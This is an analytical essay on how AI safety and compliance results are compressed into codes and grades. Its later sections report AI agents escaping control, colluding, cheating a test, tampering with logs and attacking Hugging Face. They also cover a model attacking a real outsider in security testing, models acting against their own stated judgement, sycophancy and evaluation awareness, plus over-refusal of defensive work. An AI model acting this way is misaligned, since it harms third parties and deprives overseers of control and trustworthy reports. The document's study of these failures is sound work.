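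The calculation also assumes that testers recognise the failures they see. The same benchmark used a program to mark responses as safe or unsafe. When human annotators checked 660 responses that the program had marked safe, they judged 88 of them (13 per cent) unsafe. The developers chose the sample to cover every combination of system and hazard, so this is not the program's error rate over all responses. Still, when such a program finds no failures, the result needs a margin for those it missed. Even a perfect program's result would apply only to the version of the system and the setting that were tested.

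### Averages and worst results

An obvious remedy for System B is to grade each group separately and use the lowest grade as the overall grade. Version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark did this with seven hazards, including hate and violent crime, to reduce the risk of overstating a system's safety. Version 1.0 instead bases the overall grade on the pooled responses for all hazards, although it also publishes a grade for each hazard.

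Pooling hides where failures are concentrated, whether the pooled categories are languages or kinds of harm. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) covers ten areas. On average, the models responded safely to 95.7 per cent of prompts about misinformation but only 24.3 per cent of those about privacy and impersonation. Contreras's company makes the testing tool, and each area had only 25 prompts, so the exact figures are unreliable, but chance is unlikely to explain a 71-point gap.

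A worst-result rule hides how widespread the failures are. A System C that got 21 per cent of its answers wrong in both languages would look the same as B when judged by its worst language, although it would give 14 times as many wrong answers in the city. In a milder case, from the version 0.5 results, five of the 13 systems were "high risk" overall, but only three of those were high risk on every hazard.

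*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-point rating for AI systems. An assessor makes about 80 separate judgements, covering everything from the system's purpose to its monitoring. If even one of them is "Lagging", the lowest score, the whole system can rate no higher than 2, the grade for falling short of baseline industry expectations. A team that kept poor records of how it chose its model would get the same overall rating as one that had no plan for shutting down a harmful system. Kim and colleagues partly make up for this by including all the separate judgements in the assessor's report.

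Taking the worst result can still be the right choice, especially when the levels of a scale can't meaningfully be added together. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) scores medical advice from 0 to 5 for severity. Telling a patient to stop taking insulin scores 5 and suggesting a saline rinse scores 1, but five saline rinses are not as bad as stopping insulin. The overall score is therefore the highest severity present. A second number counts the categories of risk in the response, which recovers some of the breadth that the maximum loses.

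Judging a system by its worst result also creates a statistical problem. Suppose testers put 50 questions to System A in each of ten languages and apply the 2 per cent rule to each language. One wrong answer in 50 is exactly 2 per cent, so A must answer every question correctly to pass. Its true error rate is 1.5 per cent, so it has a 47 per cent chance of passing in one language and about one chance in 1,900 of passing in all ten. A good system would almost certainly fail, and each added language would make failure more likely. A worst-result rule therefore needs large samples for every group, or it gives developers a reason to test fewer groups.

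Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, let readers switch between the two kinds of rule. They took 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks, presented each one to 18 models in several reworded forms and in a simulated deployment, and scored how safely the models responded. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both averaged about 72.4 out of 100. When only the lowest score on each item counted, Gemma fell to 50.3 and Llama to 35.8. Llama's safety seems to have depended much more on how the request was presented, a difference the averages didn't show. Some of the fall is inevitable, because the lowest of several scores can't be above their average, and chance variation pushes it down further. The "worst-case" figure is also an average of the lowest scores across all items, so a model could still fail badly on one kind of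 request without its figure standing out.

### Why the full record is never worse

Each of these rules discards information. For some users, a good summary could still be as useful as the full record, but no summary can be more useful, provided that the user can process the record without using time or other resources. This limit follows from one half of a theorem in Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). It holds because anyone who has the record can work out the code and act exactly as they would have with the code alone, so having the record can only add options.

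Suppose a council gets 30 per cent of its questions in the second language, its own staff currently get 3 per cent of answers wrong, and half the products coded `satisfied` are like A and half are like B. If the council has only the code, buying a product means an expected error rate of 4.25 per cent, halfway between A's 1.5 and B's 7, so it keeps its staff. If it has the record, it can buy the product if it is like A and keep its staff if it is like B, which lowers its expected error rate from 3 to 2.25 per cent. The city office would get 1.5 per cent from either product, so having the record doesn't change its error rate.

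The other half of the theorem, which is harder to prove, says that if every possible user does at least as well with one source of information as with another, the second source must be a degraded copy of the first. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* describes such a copy as one that can be generated from the first source by adding randomness. Most pairs of summaries are not related in this way. An assessor can work out both an average grade and a worst-language grade from the record, but can't work out either grade from the other, so neither is better for everyone. The average serves the city office well because its claimants resemble the people in the test. A council that doesn't know which languages its residents will use has more reason to want the worst-language grade.

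### Replies in favour of coarse codes

Reading records takes staff time. For the council just described, reading the record reduces the expected error rate by 0.75 percentage points, or 300 wrong answers in a month of 40,000 questions. That would justify several days of an analyst's time. The same effort would be wasted at the city office. An organisation that buys hundreds of minor tools might spend more on reading records than the mistakes would cost it. *AILuminate* defends its single top-level grade on similar grounds, saying that it helps people without technical training decide whether to buy or release a system.

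Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore their dashboard and then fill in a questionnaire. Twenty agreed that they understood what the displayed score meant, but only ten agreed that they understood what it did *not* represent. The sample was small and the answers were self-reported, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a summary can be easy to read even when its limits are unclear.

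The economics paper *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) shows that a certifier who wants to inform the public as fully as possible may do better by publishing less detail. The argument depends on certification being voluntary. A company with a mediocre product won't pay for a certificate that reveals its mediocrity, but it may pay for a simple "pass", because buyers will then assume the product is about as good as the average one that passed.

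Suppose that products are spread evenly between 0 and 100 in quality, each company knows its own product's score, and buyers value a product at their best guess of its quality. Certification costs a company the equivalent of 40 points. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only products scoring 80 or more gain from applying, so the uncertified ones average 40. A product that scores 70 would be worth 70 − 40 = 30 to its maker if certified, but buyers value it at 40 if it stays uncertified. Buyers learn only the average quality of the uncertified products, which make up four-fifths of the market.

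If the certifier instead publishes only a pass for scores above 50, the products that pass average 75 and the rest average 25. Passing is worth 75 − 40 = 35 even for a product that scored 51, so everyone above the pass mark applies. Under a mixed scheme, which Harbaugh and Rasmusen call honors grading, the certifier announces a plain pass for scores between 40 and 80 and exact scores above 80.

| What the certifier publishes | Who applies | Typical error in buyers' guesses |
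|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 80 and above | 21 points |
| Pass or fail | above 50 | 14 points |
| Pass, with exact scores from 80 | above 40 | 10 points |

The errors in the table are square roots of the average squared error, the measure that Harbaugh and Rasmusen's certifier tries to minimise. The advantage of pass-or-fail grading depends on the cost of applying. If applying costs 20 points, everyone above 40 applies under exact scores, and the typical error is 7 points, half the error under pass or fail. The mixed scheme still has the smallest error, about 4 points. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that publishing only exact scores is never the most informative scheme as long as applying costs something.

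Blackwell's theorem still holds here because it compares a record with a summary of the same record, whereas in Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model the choice of summary changes which products have a record at all. When the law requires every company to take part, that effect disappears, and so does this reason for coarse grades. Product labels fit this prediction. Of 174 voluntary environmental labels in developed countries, only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels gave fine or exact grades. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use.

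For AI, the argument therefore supports coarse codes in voluntary schemes such as the proposed risk manifest, at least while preparing the evidence is expensive. It supports them much less for the high-risk systems covered by the AI Act, whose providers will have to produce the evidence anyway. The model also gives each product one quality score for all buyers, but System B is better than A for people who write in the main language and far worse for everyone else.

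## Events, judgements and complaints for which the form has no field

System B's wrong answers in the second language were at least in the evidence record, where anyone could find them in an afternoon. Other facts are never recorded, or are recorded under the wrong name, because the people who designed the form did not foresee them. Adding a field works well for some refusals, less well for incidents, and hardly at all when the person filling in the form has no power over what happens next.

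### Who ends up in "other"

Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, studied classifications of diseases, nursing work and race, and argued that every category favours one point of view and silences another. They thought this unavoidable, and called it dangerous rather than bad. A classification benefits some people and harms others, and most people who live with it hardly notice that somebody chose it. Sometimes a person's life conflicts with the category assigned to it, which Bowker and Star call "torque". One of their cases is apartheid South Africa, where officials classified people by race and sometimes reclassified them.

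A residual category is a class such as "other" or "insufficient evidence" that collects whatever does not fit the named classes. *Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) lists common ones, including "don't know", "refused to answer", "not elsewhere specified" and "incoherent". A single label can cover people who have almost nothing in common. An "incoherent" answer to a survey may come from someone with Alzheimer's disease, someone struggling with a foreign language or someone who is tired of surveys, and the data don't distinguish them.

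Rare cases are especially likely to end up in a residual category. The Australian and New Zealand classification of occupations had 77 groups for jobs "not elsewhere classified", and its managers put an occupation in one of them if too few people did it. Star points out that this rule makes the Prime Minister a residual case, and that a similar rule for diseases would make a few cases of bubonic plague residual too.

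The early years of AIDS show what can happen when cases fit no existing category. In the late 1970s, doctors in San Francisco began to see Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer previously found mainly in elderly men of Jewish or Eastern European descent, in healthy younger men. Most of the patients seemed to be gay, so one early name for the disease was "gay-related immune deficiency". That name did not cover health workers or people who had received blood transfusions, and Star reports that their cases remained unexplained and uncategorised for several years. The lack of a recognised diagnosis could also isolate patients. A teenager with the sarcoma in 1979 might not have known of anyone else who had it. People who share a recognised diagnosis can find each other and campaign, as AIDS patients later did.

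A named category can conceal more than "other" does. Star met a homeless man in San Diego who was HIV-positive and sold his prescribed drugs to buy food. He was counted in the health statistics as a patient receiving treatment. If he had been listed under "other", somebody might have wondered why. This kind of error is probably the more serious one for compliance codes, because a valid value doesn't prompt a program to check further.

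Residual categories are still worth having. A doctor who doesn't know why a patient died should be able to write "unknown", because a forced guess would look like a finding. But a doctor in a hurry will write it too often.

### Refusals that look like faults

An AI agent may decline a request from another agent. Many of the protocols agents use to communicate run over HTTP, the web's basic protocol, and use its status codes to report problems, such as 404 for something missing and 500 for an internal fault. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 18 protocols and argues that these codes cannot distinguish a refusal on policy grounds from a technical failure. The requesting agent can't easily tell whether the other agent timed out, lost its connection or refused.

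Repeating a request makes sense after a timeout, but after a refusal it wastes effort, and offering the request to one agent after another until one accepts could defeat the policy behind the refusal. Yuan and colleagues expect some tasks to go to the wrong agent and others never to get done. Developers can write their own code to guess what an error meant, but each will do it differently. The survey relies mainly on the protocols' specifications, so it shows that the confusion is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens.

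*OpenAgenet* (2026), a protocol description from November, adds its own error codes to HTTP's for problems such as an invalid signature, an unauthorised domain or conflicting versions. It also warns developers not to treat every HTTP "success" code as proof that an agent's information has been published. But none of its error codes covers an agent that understands a properly authorised request and declines it.

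The wider web has a similar problem, and there a new code looks like a good solution. Browsers sometimes request a page before the user has clicked on it, to save time. Servers that decline these speculative requests commonly send 503, "Service Unavailable", and their operators then see a spike in 503s and conclude that something has broken. *The Purpose Declined HTTP Status Code* (Nottingham, 2026) proposes a separate code, 419, for a request that a server declines because of the request's declared purpose. The server has a single, known reason to report. Nottingham's one security concern is that the code could reveal something about the server's internal state.

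Website owners may be less open about how they treat AI agents. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) reports that about one in five sites refused a visitor that identified itself as an AI agent. Most of these refusals matched no published policy, and they stopped when the same agent claimed to be a browser. On most of the affected pages, the refusals also changed what the agents told their users, so a code meaning "this site does not serve AI agents" would help those users. However, site owners would have to choose to send it, and an agent can already avoid the refusal by lying about what it is.

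### The reasons that models give

Chatbots usually refuse in words, which convey more information than a status code. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, put 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and sorted the 3,200 responses. The models complied fully with 17 per cent of the requests and partly with 4 per cent. The researchers classified the refusals by the reason the model gave.

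| Reason given | What the model tells the user |
|---|---|
| None | It declines without explaining why |
| Capacity | It lacks the ability, access or knowledge |
| Policy | Its rules or training do not allow it |
| Ethics | The request is harmful, illegal or wrong |

Most of the models relied on ethical reasons for refusing, which place the blame on the user. In 2 per cent of cases the provider's interface returned only an error indicating that a safety filter had blocked the request. Li and colleagues describe this as a maximally bare refusal, but software that handled all errors alike would treat it as a fault.

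A `refusal_reason` field with these four values would be practical. Two people who independently coded 100 responses agreed on the reason every time, and an AI judge matched their final answer for 72 of the 77 refusals in that set. But the field would record only the stated reason. A refusal could cite inability when the real cause was the model's training, and the wording alone would not reveal this. Li and colleagues had a related problem with classifying compliance, because responses sometimes announce a refusal and then provide the answer. They ignored the announcement and judged what the model delivered, but there is no equally simple way to check a model's reasons.

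### One refusal, three scores

Even when a refusal is recorded accurately, different tests score it differently. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran AI agents on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges, with three attempts at each. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs and scored 0 per cent. Kassianik and colleagues warn that the score reflects the model's safeguards and is not evidence that it lacks the ability. A benchmark that counts rule-breaking responses, as AILuminate does, would presumably record no violations in the 117 runs, but a security firm testing a client's systems with permission would find the model unhelpful.

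Refusals can also reverse a ranking. The last column of this table follows from the refusals and success rates that Kassianik and colleagues report.

| Model | Runs refused | Runs solved | Success rate, refusals counted as failures | Success rate, refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 93 | 79.5% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 77 | 65.8% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 11 | 9.4% | 100% |
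| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0 | 0% | no runs left |

Sol ranks worst of the three GPT-5.6 models under one rule and best under the other. Neither figure is a fair measure of ability. The challenges Sol accepted may have been easier than the ones it refused, and there were only 11 successful runs.

The same researchers also had the agents investigate past attacks using security logs. For this task, the benchmark lists refusals beside the score but deducts nothing for them, and an agent that refuses partway through a run can still earn points for a later answer. Fable 5 refused in 5 of its 93 runs, although the work was defensive. The count is approximate because the software identifies refusals partly by looking for phrases of apology or inability.

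Recording refusals separately from successes and failures would take little effort and would prevent the worst misreadings. Somebody would still have to decide whether each refusal was right, which depends on the request. The benefits chatbot should refuse to help a claimant hide income from the office, but refusing to explain the application deadline should count against it.

### Four codes for 480 incidents

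Incident codes need to cover missing evidence as well as non-compliance. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, excluding scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. They used software to search the reports for signs that the organisation involved had met nine provisions drawn from the AI Act, NIST's voluntary risk framework and the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. For each provision that applied, the incident received one of four codes: compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or insufficient evidence.

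The study counts 77.1 per cent of the incidents, about 370, as non-compliant with Article 72 of the AI Act because the reports held no evidence of the post-release monitoring it requires. The GDPR applied to 219 incidents. By the study's percentages, 8 of these were compliant, 9 were non-compliant and 202 had insufficient evidence. Results were better under the NIST framework, where 48.8 per cent of incidents showed high alignment, largely because organisations had suspended or withdrawn the system, typically after the harm and under outside pressure.

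The results under the two European laws differ partly because of how Mumtaz and colleagues coded missing information. They coded an incident as non-compliant with the AI Act when public reports didn't mention monitoring, but usually used the residual category under the GDPR when reports didn't mention data-protection safeguards. If they had treated silence under the AI Act as they did under the GDPR, much of the 77.1 per cent would have moved to "insufficient evidence". They acknowledge that missing documentation can mean that an organisation did nothing or that it published nothing, and that their codes are no substitute for a legal ruling. In law, none of these incidents could have breached Article 72, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply.

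Of the 24 incidents that organisations detected through their own monitoring, 87.5 per cent were coded as at least partially compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3 per cent of the 456 that outsiders brought to light. Mumtaz and colleagues take this as a strong sign that internal monitoring helps, but caution that the group is small and that well-run organisations may be better at both detection and compliance. The comparison is also partly circular, because the software used the way an incident came to light as one of its two indicators of monitoring. An organisation that found its own failure was therefore more likely to be coded as compliant.

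No new field would have helped here. "Insufficient evidence" was available throughout, and the difficulty was in deciding when to use it.

### The July 2026 incident on the same form

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that on 26 August OpenAI released the findings of its investigation and outside researchers released theirs. The nine provisions that Mumtaz and colleagues used are a research tool and not an official reporting form, but they come from real rules and are easy to try on this case.

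| Provision | What bears on it | Likely code |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: monitoring after release; serious-incident reports | The agents were under test, not on the market | Probably does not apply |
| GDPR: safeguards for automated decisions | The agents were not making decisions about individuals | Does not apply |
| NIST: communication | OpenAI published a technical report | Compliant |
| NIST: accountability | OpenAI investigated and let outside investigators in | Compliant |
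| NIST: monitoring, response and withdrawal; GDPR: breach notification | How and when the companies detected, contained and reported the attack | Could be any of the four |

Only favourable codes are immediately clear. More importantly, all nine codes describe what an organisation did before or after something went wrong, not what the AI agents did, so they would be the same if a single agent had strayed from its task.

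METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on a total of six days' work at OpenAI by two staff from METR, an independent evaluator, and a researcher from Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, summarised the findings in a post with the same title. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments communicated on an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had developed a general way to cheat on the test they were taking. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the cheating, sometimes trying to tamper with logs. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that their main motive was probably to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

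*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, posted on the forum LessWrong, includes the reasoning of an agent that judged another agent's conduct malicious and decided not to take part. Somebody trying to prevent the next incident would want to know why that agent behaved differently from those that took part, but an incident form has no obvious place to record agents that did nothing wrong.

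New fields could easily capture some of what is missing, such as how many agents were involved, whether they communicated and whether they tried to alter records. Regulators could then count such cases, and the fields would prompt companies to look for them. The field on altering records is especially important because the other codes depend on those records.

Motive is harder to record. If a form had offered a list of motives in June, "theft of data" would surely have been on it, and a company filling it in quickly might well have chosen that. METR's account of the motive came from people who had studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning on site, and even they presented it as a judgement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry should establish, among other things, whether the agents deceived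 people, whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

An inquiry also depends on access, and a longer form would not settle the dispute over METR's access to OpenAI. METR states that OpenAI made no redactions important to METR's conclusions beyond those noted in the report. But a commenter on LessWrong criticised OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation, and called for the kind of access that American transport-accident investigators have.

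### When the numbers are good and the testers are uneasy

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In an account published that May, the company said that its standard evaluations had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the new version in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy, and the company released the update because the measured results were good.

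Star's account of monitoring systems helps explain why a warning like this is easy to dismiss. A squiggle on a seismometer may be an earthquake, a nuclear test or an equipment fault. People often file odd readings as faults until enough of them accumulate for somebody to look at them together. At OpenAI, a few testers had a vague feeling, while the numbers were clear. The numbers were also less independent of the training than they looked. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A test of whether users liked the result was therefore poorly suited to finding the problem.

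In response, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. This in effect adds a field to the form, which would help if the same failure returned but would not catch a different one that nobody had named. The company also said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality and reliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the comparison tests looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to add an optional trial phase for users.

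The testers had already raised their concern, so the power to block a launch addresses the actual failure. A prose field such as the risk manifest's `known_gaps` could have recorded it, but would not have obliged anyone to act on the concern.

There is also a case for the original decision. Expert testers presumably have doubts about many releases that turn out well, though OpenAI's account doesn't give a figure for how often this happens. If they are uneasy about half of all updates, letting their unease stop a launch would delay many releases and prevent little harm. A company could find out how often such concerns are justified by recording all of them before each launch and checking them later. A new field on the form would be a good place to record them, although it would be most useful after several launches.

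### People who object to the system itself

The testers at least worked with the company that made the decision. People subject to a public body's AI system are usually further from the decision-makers, and their objections reach the record through the body's own documents. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) examined 22 documents about three American deployments. They looked at who speaks in each document, what words describe the public's contribution, and which objections appear in other sources but not in the official ones. Building on Scott's idea of legibility, they argue that agencies fix the categories for public input before any meeting, so an agency's records leave out the objections most likely to restrict it.

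In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool that scores a family's risk when somebody reports suspected child maltreatment to the county's hotline. The county wrote that community engagement had been a priority and counted six meetings about the project. The outside participants named in its evaluation were service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The families whose data the tool uses do not appear as participants in any of the documents. Earlier research with affected families had recorded an objection to treating poverty as a sign of maltreatment, but no official document mentions this objection, even as a point the county considered and rejected.

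The county's later evaluation measured accuracy and racial gaps in the rate at which staff opened investigations. Those figures can mislead, because anyone who looks only at final decisions may credit the tool with corrections its users made. In a separate study that Pandey and Saxena cite, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between Black and white children, but the workers who used it reduced the gap to 9 per cent by drawing on their own assessments.

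Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. People did get to speak at a hearing in September 2020, where the organiser Tawana Petty said that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. One council member defended the contract by saying that victims of crime wanted every possible tool, and the council voted to extend it. Pandey and Saxena conclude that the council treated a claim about racial injustice as one preference to weigh against others.

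This reading is plausible, but a council that had fully understood Petty and disagreed would have left much the same record. The account of the hearing comes from WDET, a local radio station, so it is weak evidence of what the city's own minutes omitted. The two researchers also chose cases with organised opposition. Deciding what is "absent" from a document takes judgement, and they resolved their differences by discussion without publishing a measure of how often they had agreed.

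A new field would do little in these cases if no decision depended on it. The proposed extension to OSCAL already has a property for public input, `stakeholder_consultation_ref`, and Allegheny County could have filled it with a reference to its six meetings. A program could confirm that the reference existed, but not that any of the families had attended. Pandey and Saxena expect more elaborate records to filter the public's views in the same way, only "at a higher resolution". Even so, they recommend that agencies publicly document dissenting testimony and demands not to deploy a system. These positions are compatible because journalists, courts and later councils can use a written objection even if it doesn't change the decision at hand.

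Oakland, California, did better because of its law. Its police need the city council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. The council must consider the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission and then find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions that set Oakland apart: a power of binding refusal, written into law in advance; a review body independent of the police; a burden of proof on the agency that wants the technology; and a compliance review every year. The law therefore gave residents' objections a place in the decision before anyone knew what they would be.

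Detroit passed an ordinance in 2021 that requires a hearing and a council vote on new surveillance technology, but it has an exception for "exigent circumstances", and the police decide what those are. Oakland's commission consisted of nine volunteers with no full-time staff to gather information, and a 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to hand over documents the commission had requested.

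## Behaviour that changes with the version, the setting and the test

Oakland's law requires approval at the start and a review every year. That is probably often enough for a camera but may not be for an AI product, because the company behind it can change the model several times a year. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 in use by June 2026 and had released two successors by 9 November. A council that approved the product in the summer could be running a quite different system by Christmas under the same contract.

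Using a system's code to justify a purchase means inferring that the system will behave acceptably in use because it behaved acceptably in tests, the tests resemble the way people will use it, and it hasn't changed since. The neighbouring council's purchasing program relies on this whole inference, although `satisfied` records only the test result. A larger test would reduce the sampling error, but it wouldn't help if the supplier has since changed the model, a council uses the chatbot differently, or the model behaved well because it had detected that it was being tested.

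### One product name, several systems

An AI product combines a model with the deploying company's instructions, tools such as web search, filters on inputs and outputs, and sometimes other AI agents. The benefits office could change any of these without renaming its chatbot. An instruction to keep answers short might make the chatbot omit caveats that self-employed claimants need. A tool for looking up claims would give it access to personal data that it could leak. If the housing department's agent passed it an outdated rule, it might repeat the rule to claimants. In OpenAI's July incident, agents that could communicate developed a way to cheat within hours, and a test of one agent at a time could easily have missed this.

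A model update can improve some behaviours and worsen others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in long conversations the model handled biological-weapons topics better than Opus 5 did, but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. When run as an agent without its usual safeguards, it helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests least often. Sonnet 5 improved on its predecessor by most of Anthropic's measures but was slightly more susceptible to harmful instructions from whoever deploys it. A buyer who cares about surveillance can't assume that a result for Opus 5 also holds for Opus 5.5, even if the newer model is better overall.

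The most detailed measurements of this kind followed an accident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models' hacking ability in exercises with a simulated target. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the conditions were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In July 2026, Mythos 5 went outside its exercise and tried to get malicious code into software maintained by a real person unconnected with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) found that the attempted attack caused no real-world harm.

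To find out whether this was an isolated event, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*) tested eight models on 100 simulated security exercises. Each exercise named a permitted target and started the model with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers ran each exercise two to five times per model and counted the runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why they had not tried this in the other runs.

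| Model | Runs | Tried to attack an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
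| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, the attack rate fell from 60 per cent to about one run in 300. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. So a newer version may be much safer or much less safe than the one that received the code, and readers can't tell which from the version number. Some of these rates are uncertain. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often if it had had more. GPT-6 Astra said in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may act differently when they are real.

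The two zeros at the bottom of the table would get the same code, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged an attack out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of an obstacle. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that models like GPT-5.5 could attack more often where attacking is easier, so a buyer whose network has fewer obstacles than the exercises did has less reason to trust GPT-5.5's result.

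Before Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic described its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. AISI, which counted only one kind of behaviour, reported rates of 60 per cent for Mythos 5 and 8 per cent for Opus 4.8. Both findings could be right, since Anthropic was summarising many kinds of behaviour. Anthropic's assessment also warned that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, which would have been more useful to AISI's testers than the overall comparison.

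Safeguards can change behaviour as much as a new version does. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Fable 5 refused all of Kassianik and colleagues' hacking challenges, whereas Mythos 5, with such safeguards off, attempted AISI's exercises and in some runs went far beyond them. A test of one product would therefore be a poor guide to how the other behaves.

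AISI found that raising the usual caps on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability, and that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic a model is. Evaluators often test a version that differs slightly from the one on sale. METR (2026) based its findings about Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research on an early snapshot and recorded them on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release. In a later report, METR calls that snapshot "Model 3 Early", a name under which the model isn't sold.

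### What the models answered and what they did

A test can also fail to resemble use because it asks questions when the job consists of actions. AISI's replays of the July incident measured this gap. On a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary that Mythos 5 had reached just before the attack and removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue its task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, in a simulation with no internet connection, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

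With about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it prepared or carried out an attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, the number fell to three runs out of 25. A drop from 100 to 12 per cent is a large effect for a few words, but 12 per cent is still a lot for something expressly forbidden.

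Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The sixth, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, a clear gap remained for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but not for the rest.

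GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 are both in the group that frequently attacked in the replays, although they scored 0 and 0.3 per cent in the 100 exercises. The replays counted preparation, which the table above does not, and they began with an attack already under way. A model that rarely starts an attack may still finish one. Either result could have become the model's official score, depending on which test a regulator chose.

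Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for completing tasks, and so favoured reasoning towards conclusions that let it continue working. Its mistaken arguments about the maintainer all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis because they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model and their results come only from security exercises.

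The gap matters less for the benefits chatbot than for an agent. The chatbot only answers questions, so the office's 500 questions resemble its use fairly well. If the office later let the same model process applications from start to finish, a perfect score on questions about fairness or privacy would be weak evidence of how it handled the two-hundredth application.

### When the model suspects a test

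Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, also threatens the inference, because a model might behave well only when it suspects a test. AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96 per cent of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated. AISI published the work on 2 December 2026 with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figure comes from one pre-release test, as the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) makes clear. The model may also have considered that it was being tested without being convinced of it.

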